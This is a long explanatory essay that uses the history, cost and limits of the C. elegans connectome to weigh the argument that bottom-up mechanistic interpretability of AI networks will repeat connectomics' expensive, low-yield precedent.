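# Connectomics as a cost precedent for reverse-engineering neural networks

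## Wiring diagrams, artificial networks and the argument from precedent

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps nervous systems neuron by neuron and connection by connection. Neuroscientists published a nearly complete map of a worm's nervous system in 1986, and have since moved on to fruit flies and small pieces of mouse and human brain. People who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, also want to know how a large network of simple parts produces behaviour, and they disagree about whether to work upwards from the parts. Some cite connectomics as a precedent. They argue that neuroscientists mapped the parts at great expense and learned little about function, and that AI researchers who try the same thing should expect the same result.

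### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal out along another fibre, the axon. Neurons pass signals to each other at sites called synapses. In *From Pixels to Minds*, a review by the head of Google's connectomics team and a Harvard neuroscientist, Jain and Lichtman (2026) write that a neuron can have thousands of input partners and thousands of output partners, many of them far away.

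A connectome lists every neuron in a nervous system, or in a stated part of one, and every synapse between them. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, according to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*. The human brain has trillions of synapses. The data for one cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of the brain, took up 1.4 petabytes.

Connectomics differs from older anatomy in that a connectome includes every connection. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who drew the branching of neurons in the late nineteenth century, showed only the connections that fitted the pathway he wanted to illustrate. Jain and Lichtman call completeness "a blessing and a curse" because researchers can see every input a neuron receives, but they then have to find the pathway they care about among all the others.

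Making a connectome takes five steps.

1. Fix the tissue. Chemicals preserve it in the state it was in at death. For the worm, Sydney Brenner and colleagues used agar and an osmium fixative.
2. Slice it. Machines cut sections about a thousandth as thick as a hair. In a thicker section, tissue above and below a fibre would blur the picture.
3. Image it. An electron microscope photographs each slice, because ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve the thinnest fibres. Some laboratories reverse the order of slicing and imaging: they photograph the top of a block, shave that layer off, and photograph again.
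4. Segment the images. Software assigns each point in the images to a neuron, so that the cross-sections of one fibre join up from slice to slice. People used to trace the fibres by hand, and this was the most laborious part of early connectomics.
5. Proofread the result. People look for places where the software has fused two neurons or cut one in half, and correct them. E11 Bio (2024), an organisation that develops brain-mapping methods, puts proofreading at more than 95% of total project cost.

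Reconstruction is the tracing of neurons through the images, by hand or by machine. It produces a map of structure that lacks some of what matters for function. For example, dopamine and similar chemicals can change how a whole circuit behaves, often without any structural change visible under a standard microscope.

### Weights and activations

An artificial neural network consists of units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets its strength. When the network processes an input, each unit computes a value called its activation. It multiplies every incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the total. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use, while the activations change with every input.

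Three units are enough to show this. Let A and B take the input and let C give the output. The weight from A to C is 1, the weight from B to C is −1, and C's rule is to replace any negative total with zero:

C = max(0, 1 × A + (−1) × B)

If A is 5 and B is 2, C is 3. If A is 2 and B is 5, the total is −3 and C is 0. So C is the amount by which A exceeds B, or 0 if it does not. If the weight on B's connection is changed from −1 to 1, both pairs of inputs produce 7, because the network now adds A and B. The wiring is the same in both cases, with A and B each connected to C, so someone who had only a list of units and connections could not tell the two networks apart.

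In *Visualizing Weights*, an article on how to read the weights of image-recognition networks, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare these networks with brains. They write that a connectome tells neuroscientists only "which weights are non-zero". That is a little harsh, since a connectome also gives the number of synapses between two neurons, which is a rough guide to strength. But their main point is that AI researchers get for free what neuroscientists might pay a great deal for. AI researchers can look up every weight and activation, though they still have to work out what each one stands for.

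### Three kinds of functional understanding

Researchers in both fields say they want to understand their networks. "Understand" covers at least three abilities, and a researcher can have one without the others.

Prediction means saying in advance what a network will do. The evidence for it is a forecast, made before the measurement, about a case that was not used to build the model. The case might be a new input or a perturbation, in which an experimenter activates, silences or changes a chosen part of the network and observes the effect on the rest. Jain and Lichtman propose tests of both kinds, simulating a circuit's activity under varied inputs and predicting what changes when particular neurons are silenced or particular connections are removed. A model could do well on such tests even if its builders had no idea how it worked. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of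 Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks models by how well they predict the responses of real neurons.

Explaining a network means stating what its parts do and how they together produce the behaviour, in terms a person can follow. "C gives the amount by which A exceeds B" is an explanation of the first three-unit network. It is harder to say what evidence would show that an explanation is right. At a minimum, we should be able to use it to predict which changes to the network would destroy the behaviour and which would leave it intact, and those predictions should hold when someone makes the changes. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) use "functional understanding" for something close to this, namely knowledge of how a trained AI system works as a whole, and they argue that safety depends on it.

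Control means deliberately changing what a network does. The evidence for it is an intervention that reliably produces the intended change and disturbs little else. Anyone who experimented with the first three-unit network for a minute would find that raising B lowers C, and would then have some control over the network without having seen the formula.

AI researchers recognise these distinctions, at least in how they state their aims. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats better control and better prediction as separate goals, and divides prediction into predicting behaviour in novel situations and predicting capabilities that arise during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the field's aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour.

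The choice between them can decide whether a mapping project counts as a success. Jain and Lichtman think that evolution has left nervous systems full of improvised fixes, and that people working by hand will struggle to reduce them to a simple, readable model. They therefore propose that a model that predicts and generates a circuit's behaviour should count as understanding. An accurate simulation of a worm would meet that standard even if nobody could follow how it worked, though by Kästner and Crook's standard the main work would presumably remain to be done.

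### Starting from the parts or from the population

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) describe it as a bottom-up approach in which researchers examine weights and activations to find circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Taken to its limit, this approach would produce a complete bottom-up map, an account of what each of a network's smallest parts does and how the parts combine to form the whole. Not everyone in the field is attempting this, and Barez and colleagues list complete mechanistic understanding as one of six research orientations.

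A connectome identifies the parts and their connections but not their roles, so it is not yet a complete bottom-up map in this sense. Neuroscientists who favour the bottom-up approach accept this. In The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, they want to work out how a neuron's molecular make-up produces its electrical behaviour, and then how neurons together produce brain functions. They propose the worm as the test bed for "a first actual attempt", decades after its connectome became available.

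Researchers who take a population-level approach study patterns of activity across many neurons or units together, without first explaining each one. If a neuroscientist records a thousand neurons at once, their joint activity at any moment is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the point traces a path as the animal moves or decides. The path often stays in a region with far fewer dimensions, and the neuroscientist studies its shape. Mineault and colleagues call this the Hopfieldian view, after the physicist John Hopfield, and contrast it with the single-neuron or Sherringtonian view, after the physiologist Charles Sherrington.

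The closest counterpart in AI is representation engineering. A researcher might record a model's activations while it processes true statements and then false ones, and look for the direction in which the two sets differ. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept, such as truth, from the activations. Steering is adding the direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Neither probing nor steering requires the researcher to know what any single unit does.

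### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument from precedent runs as follows.

1. Complete maps of nervous systems cost decades and large sums.
2. They delivered little functional understanding.
3. Artificial networks resemble nervous systems in the respects that matter.
4. Population-level approaches return more for the money.

Therefore, those who want to understand artificial networks should put their money into population-level approaches rather than into complete bottom-up maps.

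*The Giant Hippocampus*, by the independent researcher Seol (2026), makes the most direct use of the worm as a warning. Seol points out that the worm's wiring diagram dates from 1986 and has never, by itself, fully explained how the animal turns sensation into behaviour. Seol also cites a microprocessor that engineers understand completely, but whose workings the standard methods of neuroscience failed to recover. The chip has about 3,510 transistors, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has roughly 175 billion weights, about fifty million times as many. Seol argues that if complete knowledge of the small system was not enough, complexity on that scale will not help.

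This supplies premises 2 and 3 but not premise 4, because Seol is equally unimpressed by probes, which are a population-level tool. The remedy in *The Giant Hippocampus* is a theory of which structures perform which computations, for designers to apply before training a network.

Premise 4 comes from AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary whose author works on representation engineering. It describes the returns from more than a decade and millions of dollars of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent", and recommends starting from patterns of activity across many neurons. It argues that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph. Anything that short has to leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The commentary doesn't mention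 the worm. It draws its comparisons from meteorology, biology and psychology, whose practitioners don't begin from the smallest parts either. The four-premise argument is therefore a composite, and refuting Seol does not refute AI Frontiers.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims about what particular projects cost and what came of them, so checking them means examining those projects. Premise 2 needs some care because "little functional understanding" can mean different things. Seol's complaint is about explanation, while The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle longstanding brain structure-function mystery* reports a failure of prediction, in which models of neural activity based on the 1986 diagram bore little resemblance to the activity researchers measured in living worms. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009), an updated analysis of the worm's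 wiring, states that a wiring diagram may not be sufficient for understanding function but is "likely necessary". Someone who agrees can accept that the worm's map left its function unexplained and still think the map was worth the money.

Premise 3 claims an analogy, and no amount of detail about worms or flies can establish it. Its defenders do not have to believe that language models are brains. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous workshop paper, rejects that idea and argues that the parallel is in method, since both fields began with parts they could name and count and then met phenomena that depended on how those parts were related. The argument from precedent requires that having the full wiring diagram leave function about as obscure in an artificial network as in an animal, and that the cost of closing the gap be comparably high. One obvious objection is that the wiring diagram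 "is all there is" for an artificial network, in the words of *Interpreting biological vs. artificial neural networks*, a short online note, while neurons also communicate by other routes.

Premise 4 can be read as a historical claim about neuroscience, which depends on premise 3 to apply to AI, or as a claim about AI, which researchers can test directly by comparing what the two kinds of method have achieved on actual models. If that comparison gave a clear result, the argument would have little need for the example of the worm.

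On either reading, the comparison has to apply the same kind of understanding to both sides. AI Frontiers credits representation engineering with making models more honest, more robust to attack, and able to unlearn hazardous knowledge, all of which are forms of control. Seol faults the worm's connectome for failing to explain. A method that gives control without explanation is a better investment than a map that gives neither, but showing that the method also explains more than the map would take a different kind of evidence.

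## Mapping the worm, 1963 to 1986

The first connectome began with a request in 1963 to expand the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where three scientists had just won Nobel prizes. The laboratory's director, Max Perutz, asked the Medical Research Council, which funded it, for about 20,000 square feet of extra space. According to de Chadarevian (1998), the most innovative research programme in the plan came from Sydney Brenner. Brenner had helped to discover how genes carry information and wanted to use the same genetic methods to study the nervous system. Ankeny (2001) notes that the brain was then seen as biology's "last remaining frontier". In Hobert Lab's *Worm History*, Brenner recalls explaining his views to Perutz in a letter of 5 June 1963, when he had only just started to read about nematode worms.

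### Why a worm

Brenner wanted an animal that suited genetics, had some interesting behaviour, and had a nervous system small enough to describe completely, synapse by synapse. Mapping synapses required an electron microscope, which has a tiny field of view, so he looked for an animal about a millimetre long.

*The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), a history by a worm researcher, describes Brenner's search for an organism to study. The fruit fly had good genetics but about 100,000 neurons, and slime moulds had no neurons. Brenner collected other small invertebrates and gave them to Nichol Thomson, an electron microscopist, to slice and photograph. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* failed its first test because the specimen was a dauer larva, a survival form with an impenetrable cuticle. Brenner liked the species for other reasons, so he asked for a second try, and an adult worm gave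 clear pictures.

The worm has about 300 neurons, completes its life cycle in three and a half days, and lives on a plate of agar where anyone with a microscope can watch it. Every individual also has the same cells, which proved very important because none of Thomson's series of slices covered a whole nervous system.

### What Brenner expected from a wiring diagram

Brenner thought that knowing the structure of the nervous system would let researchers study separately how genes build it and how it produces behaviour. By 1973 he had a definite plan to collect mutants that behaved oddly and look for changes in their wiring, using the map of a normal worm for comparison.

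He also wanted the map to be complete, so that nobody could explain away a result by proposing a connection the anatomists had missed. Emmons reports his answer to such sceptics: "There are no other wires, we know *all* the wires!"

Emmons writes that a structural description would clearly be insufficient, though essential. But the sentence he quotes from Brenner's 1973 article describes behaviour as "very remote" from the elementary actions of genes. It doesn't address how far behaviour is from wiring, so it doesn't show whether Brenner expected the wiring to be enough.

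The more direct warning came in the 1986 paper that presented the map, *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. White, Southgate and colleagues, with Brenner as last author, thought it "unlikely" that their diagram would exactly match the functional connections between neurons. One reason was extrasynaptic signalling, in which neurons communicate by chemicals that diffuse outside synapses, which tracing cannot detect. Another was that fibres running side by side for long distances might affect each other electrically. White and colleagues still judged that reconstruction gave a fuller picture of the worm's synaptic circuits than any other technique of the time.

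Whether the worm work was a disappointment therefore depends on whose hopes it is judged against. Ankeny places the early work in a descriptive tradition and argues that such descriptions are the basis for later experiments and explanations. On that view, a map that explained little by itself could still have been well worth making. Brenner did hope for more than a description, but some of his optimism may have come from underestimating the animal. When a colleague proposed to study learning, Brenner replied that he did not think worms learned or remembered anything, although they do both.

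The mutant programme had mixed results. Brenner's group sectioned some 30 mutants with uncoordinated movement. In mutants of five genes, they found clear faults in how the motor neurons, the cells that drive muscles, grew and connected. Each animal took so much work that they could examine only one or a few per mutant, and where the wiring was badly disorganised, they could not tell which fault had come first. *Nature* rejected two of the resulting papers, and the group did not submit them elsewhere. Emmons noted in 2015 that descriptions of those wiring changes were only then being published.

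### Slices, a computer and coloured pens

The group fixed a worm, cut it in half, set the halves in resin and cut them with a diamond knife into slices about 50 nanometres thick. A one-millimetre worm yields about 20,000 such slices. They photographed every slice through the nerve ring, a dense ring of fibres in the head that is the closest thing the worm has to a brain. In simpler regions, every third slice was usually enough. Small mishaps could spoil months of work. In the first long series of slices through the head, the bars of the mesh grids holding the slices occasionally hid one, which prevented a full reconstruction of the nerve ring.

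Brenner wanted a computer to help reconstruct neurons from the photographs, and in 1969 he hired John White, a young physics graduate who had taught himself electronics and computing. White (2000) recalls in *Worm tales* that after the interview he thought Brenner was "a little mad" but might be fun to work for.

They bought a Modular I, a room-sized computer with 64 kilobytes of memory and a 22-megabyte disk, which took its input from punched paper tape. Before they could start on the neurons, they needed an operating system, a text editor, a filing system and software to drive the display. They wrote most of this in assembly language, the processor's low-level instructions. They then built a device that aligned the micrographs and copied them onto a filmstrip. They projected each frame onto a digitising tablet, where a person traced the cell outlines, and the computer stacked the outlines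 into a three-dimensional model.

The system eventually ran, and White wrote his doctoral thesis on it, but it never worked well enough to do the job. Emmons attributes this to the size of the machine and thinks the idea was a couple of decades too early. Even with a better machine of this design, a person would still have had to trace every outline, a task that modern segmentation largely automates.

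Eileen Southgate, a technician who liked to do puzzles at home, therefore did most of the reconstruction. She printed the micrographs on 12-by-16-inch glossy paper. Brenner had tried marking transparent overlays with wax pencils and felt-tips, but their points were too thick for the finest fibres and they came in too few colours. Rotring Rapidograph drafting pens solved both problems, and their ink came off with alcohol.

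Southgate and White worked from about 8,000 prints. They gave each fibre a coloured number and wrote it on the fibre's cross-section in successive prints. If two numbered fibres met at a branch, they belonged to the same neuron, and one fibre's number had to be replaced with the other's on all the prints. Once they had labelled everything, they followed each fibre through the stack again and listed its synapses. Each synapse should have appeared twice, once in each partner's list, so they rechecked any that appeared only once.

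White and colleagues reported that the most common error was human, when someone following a long, featureless bundle swapped two labels. They found mistakes by looking for improbable results, such as a fibre that joined two cell bodies or none, and they treated any departure from the expected left-right symmetry as suspect. This presumably made the map more reliable overall, but it meant that they rechecked genuine oddities in individual worms and not errors that happened to look normal.

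White gives most of the credit for the reconstruction to the technical staff. Many of them had left school in the lean years after the war, when people of their ability would normally have gone to university. They worked steadily and kept regular hours, while the scientists worked in bursts that didn't last. The council was also patient, probably more so than many funders would be now. Brenner won its support for the worm project with "much chatting up" and a one-page application. The project's first significant paper appeared in 1974, and the anatomical results came out about ten years later.

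### One map from four worms

The finished map has 302 neurons, which White and colleagues sorted into 118 classes. It also has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 neuromuscular junctions (where a neuron contacts a muscle) and 600 gap junctions (channels that carry current directly between cells). The commonly cited figure of 7,000 synapses is presumably the sum of the first two counts.

The micrographs did not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the cell that receives it. The equivalent in an artificial network is the sign of a weight, which was the only difference between the two three-unit networks.

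White and colleagues built the map from series of slices through four animals and called it a "mosaic", so it does not exactly match the nervous system of any one worm. One old hermaphrodite supplied the nerve ring and much of the front half, and another supplied the tail. The only long series through the region in between came from a male. They used a larva to check the nerve ring but did not include it in the final map.

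They could join the pieces because, where two series overlapped, the same cells appeared in the same places with much the same connections. Apart from one class that differs between the sexes, the male's motor neurons also had essentially the same connections as motor neurons further forward in the hermaphrodite. This was good evidence that a typical worm looks like the composite. But most regions came from one or two animals, so they could not tell how much individual worms differ.

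The manuscript reached the Royal Society in August 1984, in six loose-leaf notebooks labelled "The mind of a worm". It was 350 pages over the limit and would cost more than £17,000 to print. The editor accepted it without worrying much about the maps, remarking that "few will read the detail". OpenWorm's *White et al. 1986* gives the publication date as 12 November 1986. Brain researchers who worked on other animals showed little interest at first. White had presented the wiring diagram at a large meeting in 1983 and felt the talk "went down like a lead balloon".

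### About five million dollars

From White's arrival to the finished manuscript, the project took 15 years. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the cost at $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. The total is then

302 × $16,500 = $4,983,000,

or about $5 million. Their figure covers preparing and slicing the tissue, imaging it, reconstructing the neurons and proofreading the result.

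This number is rough. Zanichelli and colleagues present it as a best estimate, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary from the same project, gives about $16,000. Schons repeats the $16,500 in *Building Brains on a Computer*, but he led the project, so his figure is not independent confirmation. A one-page application also probably left no detailed budget to check against. The total depends, too, on what is counted. The listed stages leave out Brenner's search for an animal and the years of work on mutants, and it is not obvious where a computer system that never worked well enough belongs. A more inclusive total could plausibly be twice as high.

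The $5 million figure is at least believable. Over 15 years, it comes to about $330,000 a year, enough for a few salaries and some microscope time, and the mapping depended on a handful of people.

$5 million is not much by the standards of large scientific projects. The time is more striking, since 15 years for 302 neurons works out to one neuron every 18 days. The worm therefore supports the part of the first premise of the argument from precedent about decades much better than the part about money.

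The first map took decades partly because nobody had made one before. Emmons and colleagues finished a map of the nervous system in the male's tail using Thomson's old micrographs, which Donna Albertson, another member of Brenner's group, had already labelled almost completely by hand. Once they had suitable software, the work took two years, although the circuits for mating nearly doubled the number of synapses in the worm's nervous system. The cost per neuron has since fallen to about $100 in some small animals. But the effort behind the first map discouraged people for a long time, and the map of the male tail did not appear until 2012, 26 years after the original.

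### Corrections and new maps

Southgate and White's tracing has proved very accurate. In the 1990s biologists learned to use a jellyfish protein to make chosen neurons glow in living worms, which let them compare the cells' real shapes with the drawings. Emmons reports that they found one tracing error.

The list of connections needed more work. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (journal version 2011) describes the published wiring diagrams as "neither accurate nor complete and self-consistent". The diagrams could have these faults even if they contained only one tracing error, because someone can follow a fibre correctly and still miss synapses along it, or have no usable images of part of its length. The largest gap was in the ventral cord, the bundle of fibres that runs along the worm's belly. Researchers who wanted a whole network to analyse had filled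 this gap by assuming that a few reconstructed neurons were representative of the others.

For the 2011 version, Lav Varshney and colleagues combined the original data with new micrographs and later corrections, and made sure that every connection was recorded for both cells it joined. They called the result only near-complete. Some stretches of the worm had too few images, many gap junctions were probably missing because ordinary preparation makes them hard to see, and part of the rear half of the body still came from the male. The additions showed that the original map had missed some connections, as Brenner's sceptic had suspected, but they did not change the basic picture of the nervous system, including its classes of neurons and their simple, mostly unbranched shapes.

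Zanichelli and colleagues describe the two main remappings since then. In 2019 Cook and colleagues published new connectomes for both sexes, corrected earlier errors, and estimated the strength of each connection from the number of consecutive slices its synapses spanned. In 2021 Witvliet and colleagues published maps of worms at different stages of development and found that some chemical synapses differ between genetically identical animals, which could not have been learned from a mosaic. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the wiring so uniform that mapping more worms may add little compared with mapping animals whose nervous systems vary more.

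## What the worm's wiring diagram explained and what it missed, 1985 to 2026

The wiring diagram explained some of the worm's behaviour even before White and colleagues finished it. They published their reconstruction of the ventral cord in 1976, and Emmons writes that the structure of the cord's motor neurons immediately suggested how a worm crawls.

### Touch and crawling

One set of motor neurons looked suited to driving the worm forward, and another set, with the opposite polarity, to driving it backward. A third set inhibits the opposite side of the body, which would reinforce the wave of bending that moves along it. The command interneurons, a small group between the sensory and motor neurons, could select the direction.

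Anatomy could not prove any of this. White had built a system that focused a laser through a microscope's objective lens to kill chosen cells in a living worm. He and two colleagues in Brenner's group, John Sulston and Martin Chalfie, used it to kill the various classes of neuron and confirm what each did. More evidence came from *Ascaris*, a pig parasite about 100 times as long as *C. elegans*, whose neurons are much bigger but clearly correspond to those of the smaller worm. Researchers could record from these neurons with electrodes, and they verified that the motor neurons drive the body-wall muscles.

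Researchers worked out the worm's touch circuit in 1985. A worm moves forward when something touches its tail and backs away when something touches its head. Chalfie and Sulston suspected that the worm sensed touch through a set of neurons that run just under the skin and contain unusually large microtubules, tiny tubes inside the cell. When they killed these neurons, the worm no longer responded to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. The wiring diagram explained the direction of movement, since the touch cells in the tail connect to the circuit for forward movement and those in the head to the circuit for backward movement.

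This is functional understanding in the sense of explanation, because it identifies the parts, shows how they combine, and correctly implies which losses will destroy the behaviour. It also explained why a mutant called *unc-4* swims forward normally but curls up instead of reversing when touched on the head. White found that the mutant's motor neurons had the normal shape, but the ones that should drive backward movement on the belly side had lost their usual inputs and received input from the forward command interneurons instead.

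The map helped explain touch and crawling, so the second premise of the argument from precedent, that complete maps delivered little functional understanding, is false for those two behaviors. The researchers also relied on the shape and position of the cells and needed the laser to check their guesses, but they would have had far fewer guesses to check without the map.

### The nerve ring

Most of the worm's other behaviours depend on the nerve ring and the clusters of neurons around it, where Emmons reports that no clear circuits stood out. Information flowed broadly from sensory neurons to muscles, but the neurons had so many cross-connections that a few steps linked nearly any two of them. The touch circuit has few routes from skin to muscle, so knowing them explains much of how it works. The nerve ring has far too many routes for that, and the diagram does not show which of them a signal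 will take or whether it will excite or inhibit the cells it reaches.

The behaviours are also less like reflexes. A worm searching for food alternates between runs and turns. It runs more when conditions improve and turns more when they get worse, but the exact moment of a turn looks random. Explaining this behaviour therefore requires explaining how the probability of a turn changes, and a list of connections doesn't include that information.

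Some neurons also do several jobs with the same connections. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (DiLoreto, Chute and colleagues, 2019) describes a sensory neuron, ASH, that detects touch on the nose, harmful chemicals and overly concentrated solutions. Nose touch excites ASH weakly, and the command interneurons respond through one type of receptor. A concentrated solution excites ASH more strongly, and the interneurons then also respond through a second type. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings from moving worms in which some neurons changed how they encoded behaviour as the animal's state changed.

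Wiring still narrows the range of possible circuits for a behaviour. In *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, Izquierdo and Beer (2013) searched the connectome for pathways from chemical-sensing neurons to the motor neurons of the neck, then pruned the result to a minimal circuit for steering towards salt. They ended up with an ensemble of models rather than a single one. Crab circuits present the same difficulty, because different settings can give the same rhythm. Emmons is more optimistic about the male worm's tail, where his own group used graph theory, the mathematics of networks, to identify functional sub-circuits from the connections and their sizes.

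### Stimulating one neuron at a time

For decades nobody could test the whole diagram against the living animal, because the neurons were too small to record routinely with electrodes. Such tests became possible when geneticists made worms whose neurons glow as their calcium level rises, a sign of activity, and can be activated with light of another colour. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used such worms to measure how signals actually spread.

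Researchers immobilised 113 worms and recorded from each for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron with a pulse of light lasting 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and watched how the other neurons responded. Together, the recordings covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs of these neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs.

A pair counted as functionally connected if stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, by any route. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, met this standard. Pairs with a direct synapse were more likely to meet it than pairs without one, as the anatomy would suggest. But for a large fraction of the directly wired pairs, there was good evidence that no signal got through.

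Comparing synapses directly with responses can somewhat understate the connectome's predictive power, because a signal can also travel through intermediate neurons. Randi and colleagues therefore used a connectome-constrained model. Its connection strengths came from the wiring diagram, its signs (excitatory or inhibitory) were inferred from gene expression, and its timing was based on standard assumptions. When they stimulated the simulated neurons and compared the responses with the measured ones, the R² was below zero.

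R² sets a model's errors against those of a very lazy rival, which predicts the average measured response for every pair:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors, added up) ÷ (the rival's squared errors, added up)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average every time scores 0. A model with a negative score does worse than that.

That doesn't mean the wiring diagram was worthless. Randi and colleagues predicted measured responses by multiplying simulated ones by a single number, so a simulated response of zero always meant a predicted response of zero. Suppose three pairs have measured responses of 2, 3 and 4, and the simulation gives 0, 1 and 2. The best multiplier is 2.2, which gives predictions of 0, 2.2 and 4.4. The simulation ranks the pairs correctly, but the squared errors of these predictions add up to 4.8, compared with 2 for predicting the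 average, 3, for every pair.

R² = 1 − 4.8 ÷ 2 = −1.4

The simulation ranked all three pairs correctly but scored well below zero, mainly because it predicted no response where there was one. In the real data, too, pairs with large simulated responses tended to have larger measured ones, but some pairs responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost nothing.

Randi and colleagues tested whether the mismatch came from wrong guesses about the signs and strengths of connections rather than from the wiring itself. They chose the signs and strengths that best fitted their measurements, while allowing no connection that was absent from the diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor. They then measured 18 mutant worms with a defect in releasing dense-core vesicles, the packets from which neurons send out many of their extrasynaptic signals. Agreement with the anatomy was again poor, but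 better than in normal worms, which suggests that part of the mismatch came from signals that a connectome leaves out.

The clearest example is a neuron called RID, which has few outgoing connections, all weak. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. They responded strongly in normal worms, and the response shrank or disappeared in the mutants. All three also have receptors for chemicals that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to them take two or three steps and rely on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only by extrasynaptic signalling.

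Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons are active together when nobody stimulates them. Synapse counts predicted this badly, and the connectome-constrained model did better but still fairly poorly. A simulation built from the neurons' measured responses to stimulation did best. The comparison was rather uneven, because those responses came from calcium recordings of immobilised worms and the task was to predict more recordings of the same kind. Still, the result is evidence for measuring activity directly when the main goal is prediction.

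The 6% may be an underestimate. The worms were immobilised, and a connection that was silent then might matter in a moving worm. The strain was also sluggish. After receiving the drug that switches on their light-sensitive proteins, worms that were free to move averaged 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Calcium signals are slow and can hide brief events. The statistical threshold was strict, and many pairs qualified as neither connected nor unconnected, so the other 94% cannot all be called silent. Stimulating one neuron at a time would also miss a cell that responds only when two inputs arrive together.

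Randi and colleagues acknowledge that wrong assumptions about timing or other properties could explain some of the simulation's failure. The silent wired pairs and the responses to RID are stronger evidence because they do not depend on the simulation.

### The peptide network

RID's signals are neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that neurons release mostly outside synapses. In the same month, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues published *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023), a draft map of which neurons could signal to which others using neuropeptides. They drew a connection from one neuron to another if the first expresses the gene for a peptide, the second expresses the gene for a matching receptor, and their fibres run close enough together. They took the matches from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible peptide-receptor combinations and narrowed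 them to 92 pairs of genes.

Researchers didn't know how far peptides travel, so they inferred it from which neurons express the genes for each peptide and its receptor. For example, one peptide comes only from neurons in a single layer of the nerve ring, yet neurons in every layer have its receptor. The researchers concluded that peptides must cross between layers, and probably between some nerve bundles too.

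Even under the more cautious of the two main assumptions about distance, the peptide network contains 34% of all possible connections, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic network. It also includes neurons that the synaptic map leaves isolated. A pair called CAN has no chemical synapses but exchanges peptides with much of the nervous system, and the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, are well connected to the rest. Brenner had wanted to be able to tell sceptics that there were no other wires, but even a flawless map of the wires would have missed these peptide connections.

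1,522 pairs of neurons have both a peptide connection and a chemical synapse. They make up 5% of the peptide connections but about two thirds of the roughly 2,300 synaptic ones. So most pairs joined by a synapse may also signal through peptides, and the size of the synapse may be a poor measure of one neuron's total effect on the other.

The peptide map records possible signals rather than observed ones, and many of the worm's peptide receptors still have no known partner. It also rules out much less than the wiring diagram, because it connects a third of neuron pairs rather than 2.5%. The wiring diagram was so useful for touch because it ruled out nearly every pair. The peptide map can help explain a surprising response, like those to RID, after someone has measured it, but predicting the response from the map alone would be hard.

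### Simulated worms

People had been trying to simulate a working worm from its connectome long before these measurements. The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open-science project launched in 2011 to simulate the animal from its ion channels (the pores that carry current through a cell's membrane) up to its movements. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrical recordings existed for only a small subset of the channels, so the project had to infer the rest from other species. The simulated neurons drove the body but received no feedback from it. OpenWorm's model can crawl in a basic way but cannot follow a chemical trail, seek a preferred temperature or learn.

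Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, praise OpenWorm and blame its shortcomings on missing experiments: "Data was the limiting factor all along." They consider it essentially impossible to infer how neurons affect each other from behaviour, or even from ongoing neural activity, because many different sets of properties produce the same behaviour.

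Others simulated the network without a detailed body. *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations* (Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz, 2013) combined the wiring of all 302 neurons with a model of how each cell responds, since the static wiring alone could not give the responses. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues dropped biophysical detail and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these networks predict the worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to roughly two minutes would take data from an estimated 8,400 worms. The networks predict the activity without explaining it, and they leave out the senses and behaviour.

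BAAIWorm, also from 2024, added what OpenWorm had lacked, feedback from what the body encounters to the neurons. It has 136 detailed neurons, 96 muscles and a simulated environment, and it reproduces the zigzag path of a worm heading for an attractive chemical. Deleting its synapses or gap junctions disrupts forward movement, so the wiring contributes something. But its builders had electrical recordings for only five representative neurons to check the simulated cells against, and they tuned the synapses until the network's activity resembled real activity, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the synapses are right.

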